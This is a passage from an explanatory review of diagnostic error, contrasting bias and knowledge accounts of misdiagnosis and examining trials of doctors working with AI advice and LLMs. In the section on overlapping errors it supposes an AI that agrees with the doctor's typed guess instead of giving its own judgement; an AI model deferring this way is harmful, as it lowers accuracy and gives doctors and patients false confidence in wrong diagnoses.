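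The cases were deliberately ambiguous, and experts might agree more on a blatant example. The biases may have been present even though the experts disagreed about them, but the disagreement means that nobody should put much trust in the labels, including those in the chart reviews that attribute most diagnostic errors to faulty thinking. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, researchers tried to avoid hindsight bias by writing down the correct diagnostic process before they collected any data, which is possible in a laboratory but not with old hospital records.

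People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) concede that physicians who know how bias affects clinical judgement may still not believe they are vulnerable to it, and suggest that overconfidence may be one of the most powerful obstacles to debiasing.

A bias is hard to correct partly because it leaves no trace for the doctor to find. When the doctor who diagnosed pneumonia looks back over the decision, the fever, the shadow on the X-ray and the nurse's note are all respectable reasons for it. None of them shows that pneumonia came to mind first because of the four earlier patients. A doctor who does suspect a bias also needs to know its direction and strength. Even then, as Croskerry and colleagues admit, the doctor may be unable to stop believing that the first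 diagnosis was right.

### Training on the disease instead of the bias

The best evidence for the knowledge account comes from a group led by Sílvia Mamede, who also co-authored both of Croskerry's 2013 papers on debiasing. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tried to protect doctors against the bias by teaching them about diseases.

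The researchers recruited 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals and gave them all a two-hour exercise. Half, chosen at random, worked on written cases of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea, and the rest worked on cases of diseases that cause jaundice. For each case, the residents gave a diagnosis, used deliberate reflection to fill in a table of alternative diagnoses, and marked the findings that fitted only one of the diseases. They then compared their tables with experts' completed tables and underlined the distinguishing findings they had missed.

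A week later the residents took part in what they thought were two unrelated studies. In one, they read several cases that already had a diagnosis and rated how likely it was to be correct. For a randomly chosen half of the residents, these included a case of viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. For the other half, they included a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The remaining cases were there to hide the purpose of the study.

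All the residents then diagnosed the same six new cases. Three patients had jaundice and seemed to have hepatitis, and three had diarrhoea and seemed to have inflammatory bowel disease, but the correct diagnosis was something else in all six. The jaundice cases could mislead residents who had just read about hepatitis, because it was fresh in their minds, while the diarrhoea cases were ordinary for them. The reverse was true for the other residents.

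By chance, 44 residents had trained on the same group of diseases as their traps, and 47 had trained on the other group. Two doctors scored each answer without knowing which resident gave it, awarding 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| | Trained on the trap diseases | Trained on the other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on trap cases | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Average score on ordinary cases | 0.36 | 0.41 |
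| Times they gave the look-alike diagnosis in three trap cases | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Times they gave the look-alike diagnosis in three ordinary cases | 0.36 | 0.25 |

On the trap cases, residents with the relevant training scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) and wrongly chose the planted diagnosis half as often. The ordinary cases came from the group of diseases without a planted case, for which the residents in the right-hand column had the relevant training. Those residents scored 0.05 higher, a difference well within what chance could produce.

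Comparing trap cases with ordinary ones in this way is the proper test of debiasing, but most studies of bias courses don't do it. Suppose a course raised doctors' accuracy by ten points on both kinds of case. Traps would still lower their accuracy by as much as before, so the course would not have made them less biased. A course that taught doctors to distrust every first impression would help them escape more traps, but it would also lead them to abandon correct diagnoses in ordinary cases. A test made up only of traps would show the improvement and miss the harm. Here each case was a trap for some residents and ordinary for others, so the result can't be due to some cases being harder.

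The design also counts against the explanation that the deliberate reflection in the exercise protected the residents by teaching them a general habit of careful comparison, which would support Croskerry. All 91 residents did the exercise, so a general habit would also have protected those who had practised on the wrong diseases, but they scored 0.24.

However, if the training added useful knowledge, as Norman's side would argue, it should have helped on ordinary cases too, and there was no clear sign that it did. The study may have been too small to detect a benefit, since the confidence interval allows a gain of up to 0.17. The size of the bias is also less certain than it looks. Mamede and colleagues stress that the scores of residents without the relevant training dropped from 0.41 on ordinary cases to 0.24 on traps, but those residents had practised on the diseases in the ordinary cases.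 Comparing untrained residents on both kinds of case gives a smaller drop, from 0.36 to 0.24.

The method used to induce availability bias comes from an earlier experiment of Mamede's, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), and it doesn't always work. Staal, Alsma and colleagues tried it on 117 residents for *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* and could not reproduce the bias. They suggest that their cases had so many possible explanations that the residents analysed them from the start.

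### Noticing the trap without escaping it

Two Dutch experiments measured what residents already knew instead of training them. The first, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), set similar traps for 62 residents. The residents then saw a series of findings and had two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a given disease. The half who were better at recognising the distinguishing findings gave the planted diagnosis an average of 0.35 times across four trap cases, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves had similar clinical experience and spent almost exactly the same time on the trap cases, about 79 seconds each.

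The second experiment was about anchoring. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested the knowledge of 68 residents and a week later gave them six cases, three of which had a conspicuous but misleading finding near the start. Again, residents who knew the distinguishing findings were misled less often than those who didn't, and the two groups did equally well on the cases without a misleading finding.

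Residents in both groups took longer over the misleading cases and felt less sure of their answers. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, even though nobody had warned them. The less knowledgeable residents hesitated just as long but gave the wrong diagnosis more often. This is probably the most direct answer to why awareness isn't enough, because these residents had a kind of awareness and it didn't prevent their errors.

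Residents' existing knowledge could not be randomly assigned, so the better-informed residents may also have differed in some other way. General ability seems an unlikely explanation, because more able residents should also have done better on the cases without a misleading finding, and the better-informed residents did not.

Seniority doesn't seem to give the same protection. Welsh, Copp and Breyer gave 124 people, ranging from medical students to practising physicians, medical scenarios that included an earlier assessment. Participants anchored on that assessment about equally at every level of training, and relied on it more when it came from someone with greater expertise. This counts against the claim that experienced doctors are immune, and fits better with the narrower claim that a doctor needs to know the findings that separate two particular diseases, which years of practice don't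 guarantee.

### Croskerry's reply

Supporters of Croskerry's theory can say that it has never had a fair test. Croskerry and colleagues wrote in 2013, before most of the disappointing trials, that one-off debiasing sessions were unlikely to work. They describe debiasing as a series of stages, from becoming aware of biases to keeping up a new habit, and a 90-minute seminar might get someone through the first. They also think that people sometimes change only after a vivid experience, such as dismissing a headache as harmless and then learning that the patient has died of a brain haemorrhage. The trials mostly enrolled students and junior doctors, who have had few such experiences, and tested them once, without refresher sessions or follow-up in practice.

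Medical schools have put little effort into teaching clinical reasoning. Croskerry and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of internal medicine course directors at 95 American schools, in which 57% of programmes had no sessions devoted to key topics in the subject.

This defence is reasonable, and nobody has run the trial that would settle it, which would give experienced doctors a long course and then count their misdiagnoses. But it is also convenient, because any failure can be blamed on too little training. The exercise that Mamede and colleagues designed was also short, a single two-hour session for junior doctors with no refresher, yet it was still working a week later. They expect the effect to fade without repetition, as it might with any training.

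Croskerry's side also relies on the review by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, which attributed only about 3% of 100 diagnostic errors to missing knowledge. Mamede and colleagues argue that such reviews can show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. In their example, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white cell count. The patient actually had a bone marrow disease that had kept the count high for some time. The reviewers classed this as a reasoning error, in which the doctor gave too much weight to one finding. But the doctor may not have known that the marrow disease could cause a high count, in which case the faulty reasoning resulted from missing knowledge.

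The knowledge side also overstates its case. Pelaccia and colleagues advise teachers not to teach debiasing at all because, they say, no evidence supports it. That advice is too strong, since the trials that found no effect were small and the meta-analyses found modest benefits. They also describe the seminar trial by Sherbino, one of their co-authors, as randomised, which it was not.

The experiments suggest that each side is right about a different part of the error. The residents learned nothing false about jaundice from reading one case of hepatitis, yet reading it made some of them misdiagnose the next patient. Bias can therefore start an error without any change in what the doctor knows. Whether the doctor then corrects the error seems to depend mostly on knowledge.

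### A warning or an answer?

The dispute affects how outside help should be designed. A warning from a colleague or a computer program to beware of anchoring should be enough if doctors generally have the knowledge they need and merely fail to check, but it will change little if they lack that knowledge or can't recall it. The Dutch residents had already slowed down and begun to doubt themselves, which is about all a warning can achieve, yet those who didn't know the distinguishing findings were still misled more often than those who did.

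They needed someone to name the other disease and tell them which finding would distinguish it. This fits the checklist experiment by Kämmer and colleagues, in which telling students to list alternatives barely helped, but giving them a printed list that contained the right diagnosis helped a lot. Naming the disease and the finding is also more practical than training doctors on every group of similar diseases, because there are many such groups and each exercise covers only one.

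In the case of the woman with the clot, the doctor would hear "could this be a pulmonary embolism, and has she had surgery recently?" instead of "consider the alternatives". The doctor could benefit from that question without noticing any bias. It would also help on Croskerry's account, because an unexpected suggestion is a good reason to stop and check. The two accounts differ only on whether the general warning would have worked as well, and on the evidence so far it probably wouldn't have.

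## When does a second opinion correct a mistaken judgement?

A second opinion corrects a mistake only if the doctor was wrong, the adviser is right and the doctor switches. It can also cause a mistake, when the doctor was right and a wrong adviser changes their mind. Second opinions make doctors more accurate overall only if they correct more mistakes than they cause.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of cases right, and an AI system alone gets 85% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong on the cases the doctor gets wrong and the cases the doctor gets right. The cases then fall into four groups, depending on whether both, only the doctor, only the AI, or neither is right, and multiplying the percentages gives the share of cases in each group.

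| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Doctor wrong | 25.5% | 4.5% |

If both are right, the AI's opinion changes nothing, and if both are wrong, it offers no correct answer to switch to. So the result depends on the other two groups. Call the share of cases with the doctor wrong and the AI right *a*, and the share with the doctor right and the AI wrong *b*. The doctor switches to the AI's answer at a rate *r* in the *a* cases and at a rate *s* in the *b* cases. Then:

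change in accuracy = *a* × *r* − *b* × *s*

If the doctor accepts good advice 60% of the time (*r* = 0.6) and bad advice 30% of the time (*s* = 0.3), the AI's advice corrects a wrong judgement in 15.3% of all cases and turns a correct one wrong in 3.2%. The doctor's accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points, to 82%.

Even if this doctor couldn't tell good advice from bad, copying the AI in every disagreement would add 15 points, because the AI is right more often. The same program that helps a trainee can harm an expert. For a doctor who is right 90% of the time, *a* is only 8.5% and *b* is 13.5%, so the same switching rates add about one point, and switching in 60% of all disagreements, whether the advice is good or bad, would lower accuracy by three.

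The 82% is also lower than the 85% the AI would have scored alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. Here the doctor keeps a right answer against wrong advice in 7.4% of cases and rejects right advice in 10.2%. Scoring lower together than the AI would alone seems to be common. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports that a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI helped when the human was the better of the two and hurt when the AI was.

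### When the errors overlap

The errors in a first and second opinion are probably not fully independent. A faint shadow on an X-ray is hard for anyone to see, and a language model working from a doctor's summary lacks any information the doctor left out.

In the extreme case, the doctor is wrong in every case where the AI is wrong. Both are then wrong in 15% of cases, *a* falls to 15%, and *b* falls to zero. The gain shrinks by only 3 points, from 12 to 9, because an AI that is never wrong when the doctor is right cannot lead the doctor to abandon a right answer.

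The gain from a second opinion shrinks more when the AI adopts the doctor's guess. Suppose the doctor types "I think this is pneumonia", and the AI then agrees in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Its accuracy drops from 85% to 77.5%, and the gain halves to 6 points. If the AI always agreed, the gain would be zero.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | AI adopts half the guesses it would have disputed |
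|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right (*a*) | 25.5% | 15% | 12.8% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong (*b*) | 10.5% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 15% | 17.3% |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 12.2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Chance that the doctor is right when the AI agrees | 93% | 82% | 79% |

The last row is for a case with only two possible diagnoses, so two wrong answers always match. When the errors are independent, a doctor who was 70% likely to be right is 93% likely to be right once the AI agrees. If the AI always agreed, the figure would stay at 70%, but its agreement would look the same on the screen. A doctor with no reason to suspect this would feel surer of a wrong diagnosis and might not order the scan that would have corrected it, a harm that the gain in accuracy doesn't measure.

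### A trial that fills in the four groups

Few trials report enough to work out *r* and *s*, but *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Eight pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, each assessed 658 cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without. The two readings were four weeks apart, and their order was randomised. The pathologists judged, for instance, whether a growth was cancerous, or whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ.

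The study produced 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without the AI and 91.7% with it. All eight improved. The four juniors gained 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the seniors, as expected for doctors with more errors to correct.

| Pathologist without AI | AI's prediction | Pairs of readings | Pathologist right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 |
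| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 |

So *r* was 473 out of 797, or 59%, and *s* was 12 out of 34, or 35%. The formula gives a gain of 8.8 points, slightly more than the actual 8.5. The difference comes from the pairs of readings the formula leaves out. In 20 of those pairs, a pathologist who had been right without the AI was wrong with it, although the AI's prediction was correct.

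Those 20 make up most of the 32 readings in which accuracy fell. Automation bias can't explain them, because there was no AI error to accept. Pathologists don't always read the same slide the same way twice. This variation must also account for some of the 473 improvements and some of the 12 adopted errors, since the pathologists did not record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. It is unlikely to explain much of the overall gain, which was about as large when Guo and colleagues compared only the first readings, half of them with the AI and half without.

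When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it, the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 34 readings, more than a third. Those 12 were only 0.2% of all 5,264 readings because the AI was wrong in just 120, and in 86 of those the pathologist had been wrong without it too.

Guo and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, the final diagnosis matched its wrong prediction in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). That percentage overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong on those tasks would have matched a wrong AI even without seeing its prediction.

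The 35% figure is the best measure of how often a wrong AI prediction led a pathologist to abandon a right answer, but it is very uncertain. With 34 readings, the margin of error runs from about 21% to 52%. That range is too narrow because all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, so the 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases.

The counts also show that real errors can be far from independent. Working without the AI, the pathologists were wrong in 17% of all readings, but in 72% of the readings where the AI was wrong.

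Suppose the AI were right in 80% of cases instead of 97.7%, and the pathologists switched answers at the same rates. If its errors were independent of theirs, they would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about 6% of all cases, roughly 26 times as often as in the trial, and the overall gain would fall to 2 points. If the errors overlapped as heavily as in the trial, the gain would disappear. The pathologists might well trust a weaker AI less, but only if they knew it was weaker. A good system can become less accurate when it is used for a harder task. When Guo and colleagues had the same model predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, which was not one of the trial's tasks, it was wrong for 103 of 386 patients.

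In the trial, underuse of advice was a far bigger problem than automation bias. In 324 readings, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and still wrong with it, even though the AI was right. That is 27 times the number of errors pathologists adopted from the AI, and it is the main reason they scored 91.7% with the AI when the AI alone scored 97.7%. The trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied some of the model's training data, and the AI may be less accurate elsewhere, so it would be rash to conclude that the pathologists should have copied it.

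### How much weight do doctors give advice?

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and then asking again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the adviser's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the adviser's answer on a scale, as a share of the original gap. A doctor who puts the chance of a clot at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has closed half the gap, so the weight is 0.5.

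Both measures need the first answer because, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out, researchers otherwise can't distinguish people who relied on good advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. In the lung trial, the final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93% of readings, but this isn't evidence of heavy reliance, because at least 83% of the diagnoses made without the AI matched it too.

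The latest evidence suggests that doctors don't discount advice from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

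This suggests that doctors who ignore an AI's advice may be just as likely to ignore a colleague's, which is mildly good news for anyone worried about underuse. But equal rates of adoption don't mean that doctors adopt the right advice. Testing that requires varying the quality of the advice as well as its label. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes an earlier experiment with chest X-rays that did both. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI and made some of it wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, while doctors with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label, so doctors' opinion of an adviser may be a poor guide to how much its advice influences them.

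Ideally a doctor would have a high *r* and a low *s*, but whatever makes people trust an AI more is likely to raise both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting an AI's advice to people who weren't doctors. With one, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed more of the correct advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%), so they trusted the AI more without getting better at distinguishing correct advice from wrong.

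The share of good decisions still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was right in 75% of trials. If it had been right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made their decisions slightly worse. When a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can't tell whether doctors have learned to judge the AI's advice or have started to trust an AI that happens to be right most of the time.

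### Borrowing an answer or removing a bias

Suppose an AI suggests pulmonary embolism to the doctor treating the woman with the clot. The doctor orders the scan, and the woman gets the right treatment. But the correct answer came from the AI, and the four earlier pneumonia patients may still be influencing the doctor's judgement as much as before. The next patient with a clot may get antibiotics if the AI is down that evening.

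This makes no difference to the woman herself, and the AI has succeeded on a broad definition of debiasing, because the bias had less effect on the final diagnosis. The distinction matters because a doctor who has only adopted the AI's answers has no protection when the AI is absent, is wrong, or makes the same mistake they do.

To tell the two apart, it isn't enough to compare trap cases with ordinary ones, as Mamede and colleagues did, because an AI's help narrows the gap in accuracy even if the doctor's own judgement hasn't changed. The doctor from the first example gets 70% of ordinary cases right. If traps cut this to 50%, the AI is right in 85% of both kinds of case, and the switching rates stay the same, then with the AI's help the doctor gets 82% of ordinary cases and 73% of traps right. The gap falls from 20 points to 9 because the doctor had more wrong answers to replace on the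 traps.

A trial therefore has to measure more than the final diagnosis. Doctors should record an answer before they see the AI's, on both trap cases and matching ordinary ones. Some should look at the case again without advice, because a second look alone changes a few answers. The trial should also include trap cases where the AI gives no opinion or a wrong one, since a doctor whose own judgement had improved would do better on those too.

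AI advice may improve a doctor's decision without the doctor copying it or changing in any lasting way. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis in difficult written cases. Experts had rated every possible plan beforehand. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the best plans 56.3% of the time. Always following the AI would have led to one of the best plans only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians can't have copied all of their good decisions from it.

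Physicians who saw the AI's advice copied it to some extent. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to pick a plan one step away from the AI's, and those plans were usually much better than ones further away. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that someone was watching over their decision.

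This evidence is encouraging but weak. Physicians without advice chose one of the best plans 47.1% of the time, and chance could explain the difference between that and 56.3%. The experiment also tested treatment decisions, where a doctor can adjust the AI's suggestion by, for example, giving a bit more fluid. A doctor can't adjust a diagnosis of pneumonia partway towards a clot, so a wrong diagnosis from an AI leaves less room to adapt.

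To find out whether using an AI changes doctors' own judgement, researchers would have to let them work with it for some weeks, take it away, and test them on new cases designed to trigger biased judgements. If they then did no better than doctors who had never used it, the AI had made them more accurate only while they were using it.

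## Do doctors diagnose written cases better with an AI's help?

Doctors diagnose written cases slightly better on average with an AI's help. In the main randomised trials, the improvement from using an LLM has ranged from nothing to 27 points out of 100. Doctors using a model have rarely beaten the same model alone.

### The first GPT-4 trial

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour each to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The group consisted of 26 fully trained doctors and 24 residents, mostly in internal medicine. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned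 the answers in training.

Doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores were barely higher with GPT-4 (median 76%) than without it (74%), an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, it scored a median of 92% on its own, an estimated 16 points above the doctors who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

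Both results are less certain than they look. The 92% comes from only 18 answers, from three runs of six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the interval for the doctors rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The final diagnoses look more promising than the overall scores. The odds that a doctor's final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of diagnoses made without GPT-4 were at least partly correct, that share would rise to about 82% with it, with a plausible range from 68% to 90%. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but its results are compatible with a benefit large enough to matter to most hospitals.

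### Why didn't the doctors match the model?

One explanation is that doctors in the GPT-4 trial underused the model's advice, which was the main problem in the lung trial. But they did not record a diagnosis before consulting it, so nobody can calculate how often they rejected good advice.

Another possible explanation is poor prompting. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and every question, while the doctors typed whatever they liked, and 9 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used ChatGPT at most once before. Doctors who used ChatGPT more than monthly gained 5 points from having GPT-4 (interval −7 to 16), and the rest lost half a point (−8 to 7). The difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap almost completely. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of a GPT-4 system designed to work through a case with the doctor, started from this explanation.

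There is a similar gap when members of the public use chatbots. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when given written scenarios, but less than 35% of the time when people described the same kind of scenario to them in conversation. The drop should be smaller for doctors, who presumably know better which details to mention.

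The scoring may also have favoured the model. A correct final diagnosis earned 2 points, while the findings for and against three candidate diagnoses earned up to 12. GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds, whereas a doctor with ten minutes per case may write down only the two findings that decide the diagnosis. The 92% therefore partly measures thoroughness, and it doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 92% of the diagnoses right.

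### A gain on management decisions

The same group then tested GPT-4 on management, meaning what to do next for the patient. A doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a lung by chance might order a biopsy at once, book one for later, or only repeat the scan if the patient does not have long to live. Several answers can be reasonable, so panels of experts wrote the marking schemes.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors worked on five such cases, again with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). On the diagnosis questions, the difference was 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors using it.

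This counts against poor prompting as a general explanation. The doctors had only basic instruction, yet they seem to have got about as much out of GPT-4 as the researchers did. But the comparison is imprecise, and the doctors could have been anywhere from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better.

Longer answers explain part of the gain. The marking schemes gave points for good ideas and took none away for bad ones. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) warned in the preprint of *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that doctors with GPT-4 might have scored better just by writing more. They checked this for the published version, and adjusting for answer length cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain another good idea.

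It is also unclear whether GPT-4 would have made patients safer. Graders judged that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. Doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

### Doctors trained to use an LLM

The largest gain comes from a study by a team in Lahore, Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The team randomly assigned 60 doctors, 58 of whom finished, to diagnose up to six cases with or without GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time.

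All the doctors had first taken a course on AI, which lasted 20 hours according to LUMS, the university that ran the trial. The trial compared those who then had GPT-4o with those who didn't, and it shows that GPT-4o helped trained doctors a great deal. The researchers also conclude that doctors critically need such education, but finding out whether the course mattered would require a group of untrained doctors with GPT-4o.

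Other factors might also explain why the gain was so much larger than in the American trial. The model was newer, and the controls scored 43% instead of 74%, which left far more room for improvement. The two trials may also have differed in how hard the cases were or how strict the graders were.

Even after 20 hours of training, the doctors using GPT-4o scored 11.5 points below GPT-4o alone (interval 5.5 to 17.5). According to LUMS, the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Some of those wins must be luck, since scores vary by chance, but others may be cases where the doctor noticed something the model missed.

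### Faster but no more accurate

Prof. Valmed is an LLM-based tool that looks up medical sources before answering. The EU has certified it as a medical device. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Doctors in the control group could use any resource except an LLM, according to the trial's registration on Veeva.

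Doctors with Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the controls. They included it in their top three in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the controls, a difference that chance could explain. They took an average of 94 seconds per case, and the controls took 206.

This failure differs from the one in the first GPT-4 trial. Prof. Valmed alone put the correct diagnosis first in only 33.3% of cases, so it could give little good advice. The doctors in its group were right 22% of the time before consulting it. They improved afterwards, but only as much as the controls did with ordinary references. Knitza and colleagues saw signs of substantial over-reliance on the tool, while under-reliance was uncommon, so underuse of advice can't be the general reason LLMs fail to help.

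The doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy did. On average, they rated themselves 39% confident before using the tool and 57% confident afterwards, but their answers after using it were right a third of the time.

Certification doesn't guarantee accurate diagnoses. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, point out that it is meant to make a product safe and consistent, not as accurate as possible. They tested three systems on 60 cases, with no doctor involved. Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 23% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 27%, and OpenEvidence, a free medical LLM, in 35%. The differences between the systems could all be due to chance.

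On other tests, the general models score much higher than medical AI tools. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in which GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%.

### The trials side by side

| Trial | Doctors | Model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
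| Diagnosis, US | 50 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 (−4 to 8) |
| Management, US | 92 | GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% | +6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan | 58 | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | 83% | +27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Rheumatology, Germany and Norway | 82 | Prof. Valmed | 35% | 33% | 33% | −1.7 (about −14 to 10) |

The first three rows show scores for reasoning or management, and the last shows the share of first diagnoses that were correct. The interval in the last row is a rough estimate based on the number of doctors and cases. The true interval is probably wider because each doctor answered three cases.

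Doctors in Pakistan closed about 70% of the gap between the controls and the model. Doctors in the American trials closed roughly an eighth of it on diagnosis and nearly all of it on management. These shares are imprecise, but they differ so much that a single habit, such as ignoring good advice, is unlikely to explain all three results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the two American results may differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or how doctors interacted with the model.

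### What the meta-analyses found

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* pooled 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, which together included 498 doctors and 7,274 case evaluations. LLM assistance improved accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29).

Staal and colleagues found exactly the same average for checklists and other reasoning tools, equivalent to perhaps three to five extra correct diagnoses per hundred hard cases. The two averages come from different doctors and cases, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, they are no reason to think that the LLMs of those years helped more than a reasoning tool that needs no computer. Mamede and colleagues compared trap cases with matching ordinary ones, but the four trials in the table did not, so their gains are weak evidence about bias in particular.

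Other reviews compare doctors with the AI itself. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models were right 52.1% of the time, about as often as non-expert doctors and clearly less often than experts. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with AI did not always beat the AI alone in studies that tested both. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general, which similarly found that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity, where each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

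People working with an AI can diagnose more accurately than the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, although they took longer. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study in which doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases.

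### Who gains, and on which answers?

Less experienced doctors usually gain more, as both the analysis of 52 studies and the lung trial found. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing an LLM's suggestions. Haematologists did much better than the others at first, but the groups did not differ significantly afterwards.

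Experts can also gain from an AI's help if the cases are hard enough. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the accuracy of mid-career orthopaedic doctors from 42% to 69% and that of senior ones from 59% to 83%, similar gains of 27 and 24 points. Neither of these studies had a control group that looked at the cases twice without an AI, so a second look may account for a little of the improvement. In the first GPT-4 trial, residents gained 3 points (interval −6 to 11) and fully trained doctors gained half a point, but the difference between the two groups is far too small to be meaningful.

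The American trials offer little evidence that AI mainly improves the worst answers, which are the ones most likely to harm somebody. In the first trial, the 25th and 75th percentile scores were both 3 points higher with GPT-4. In the management trial, the 25th percentile rose by 8 points and the 75th by 6.

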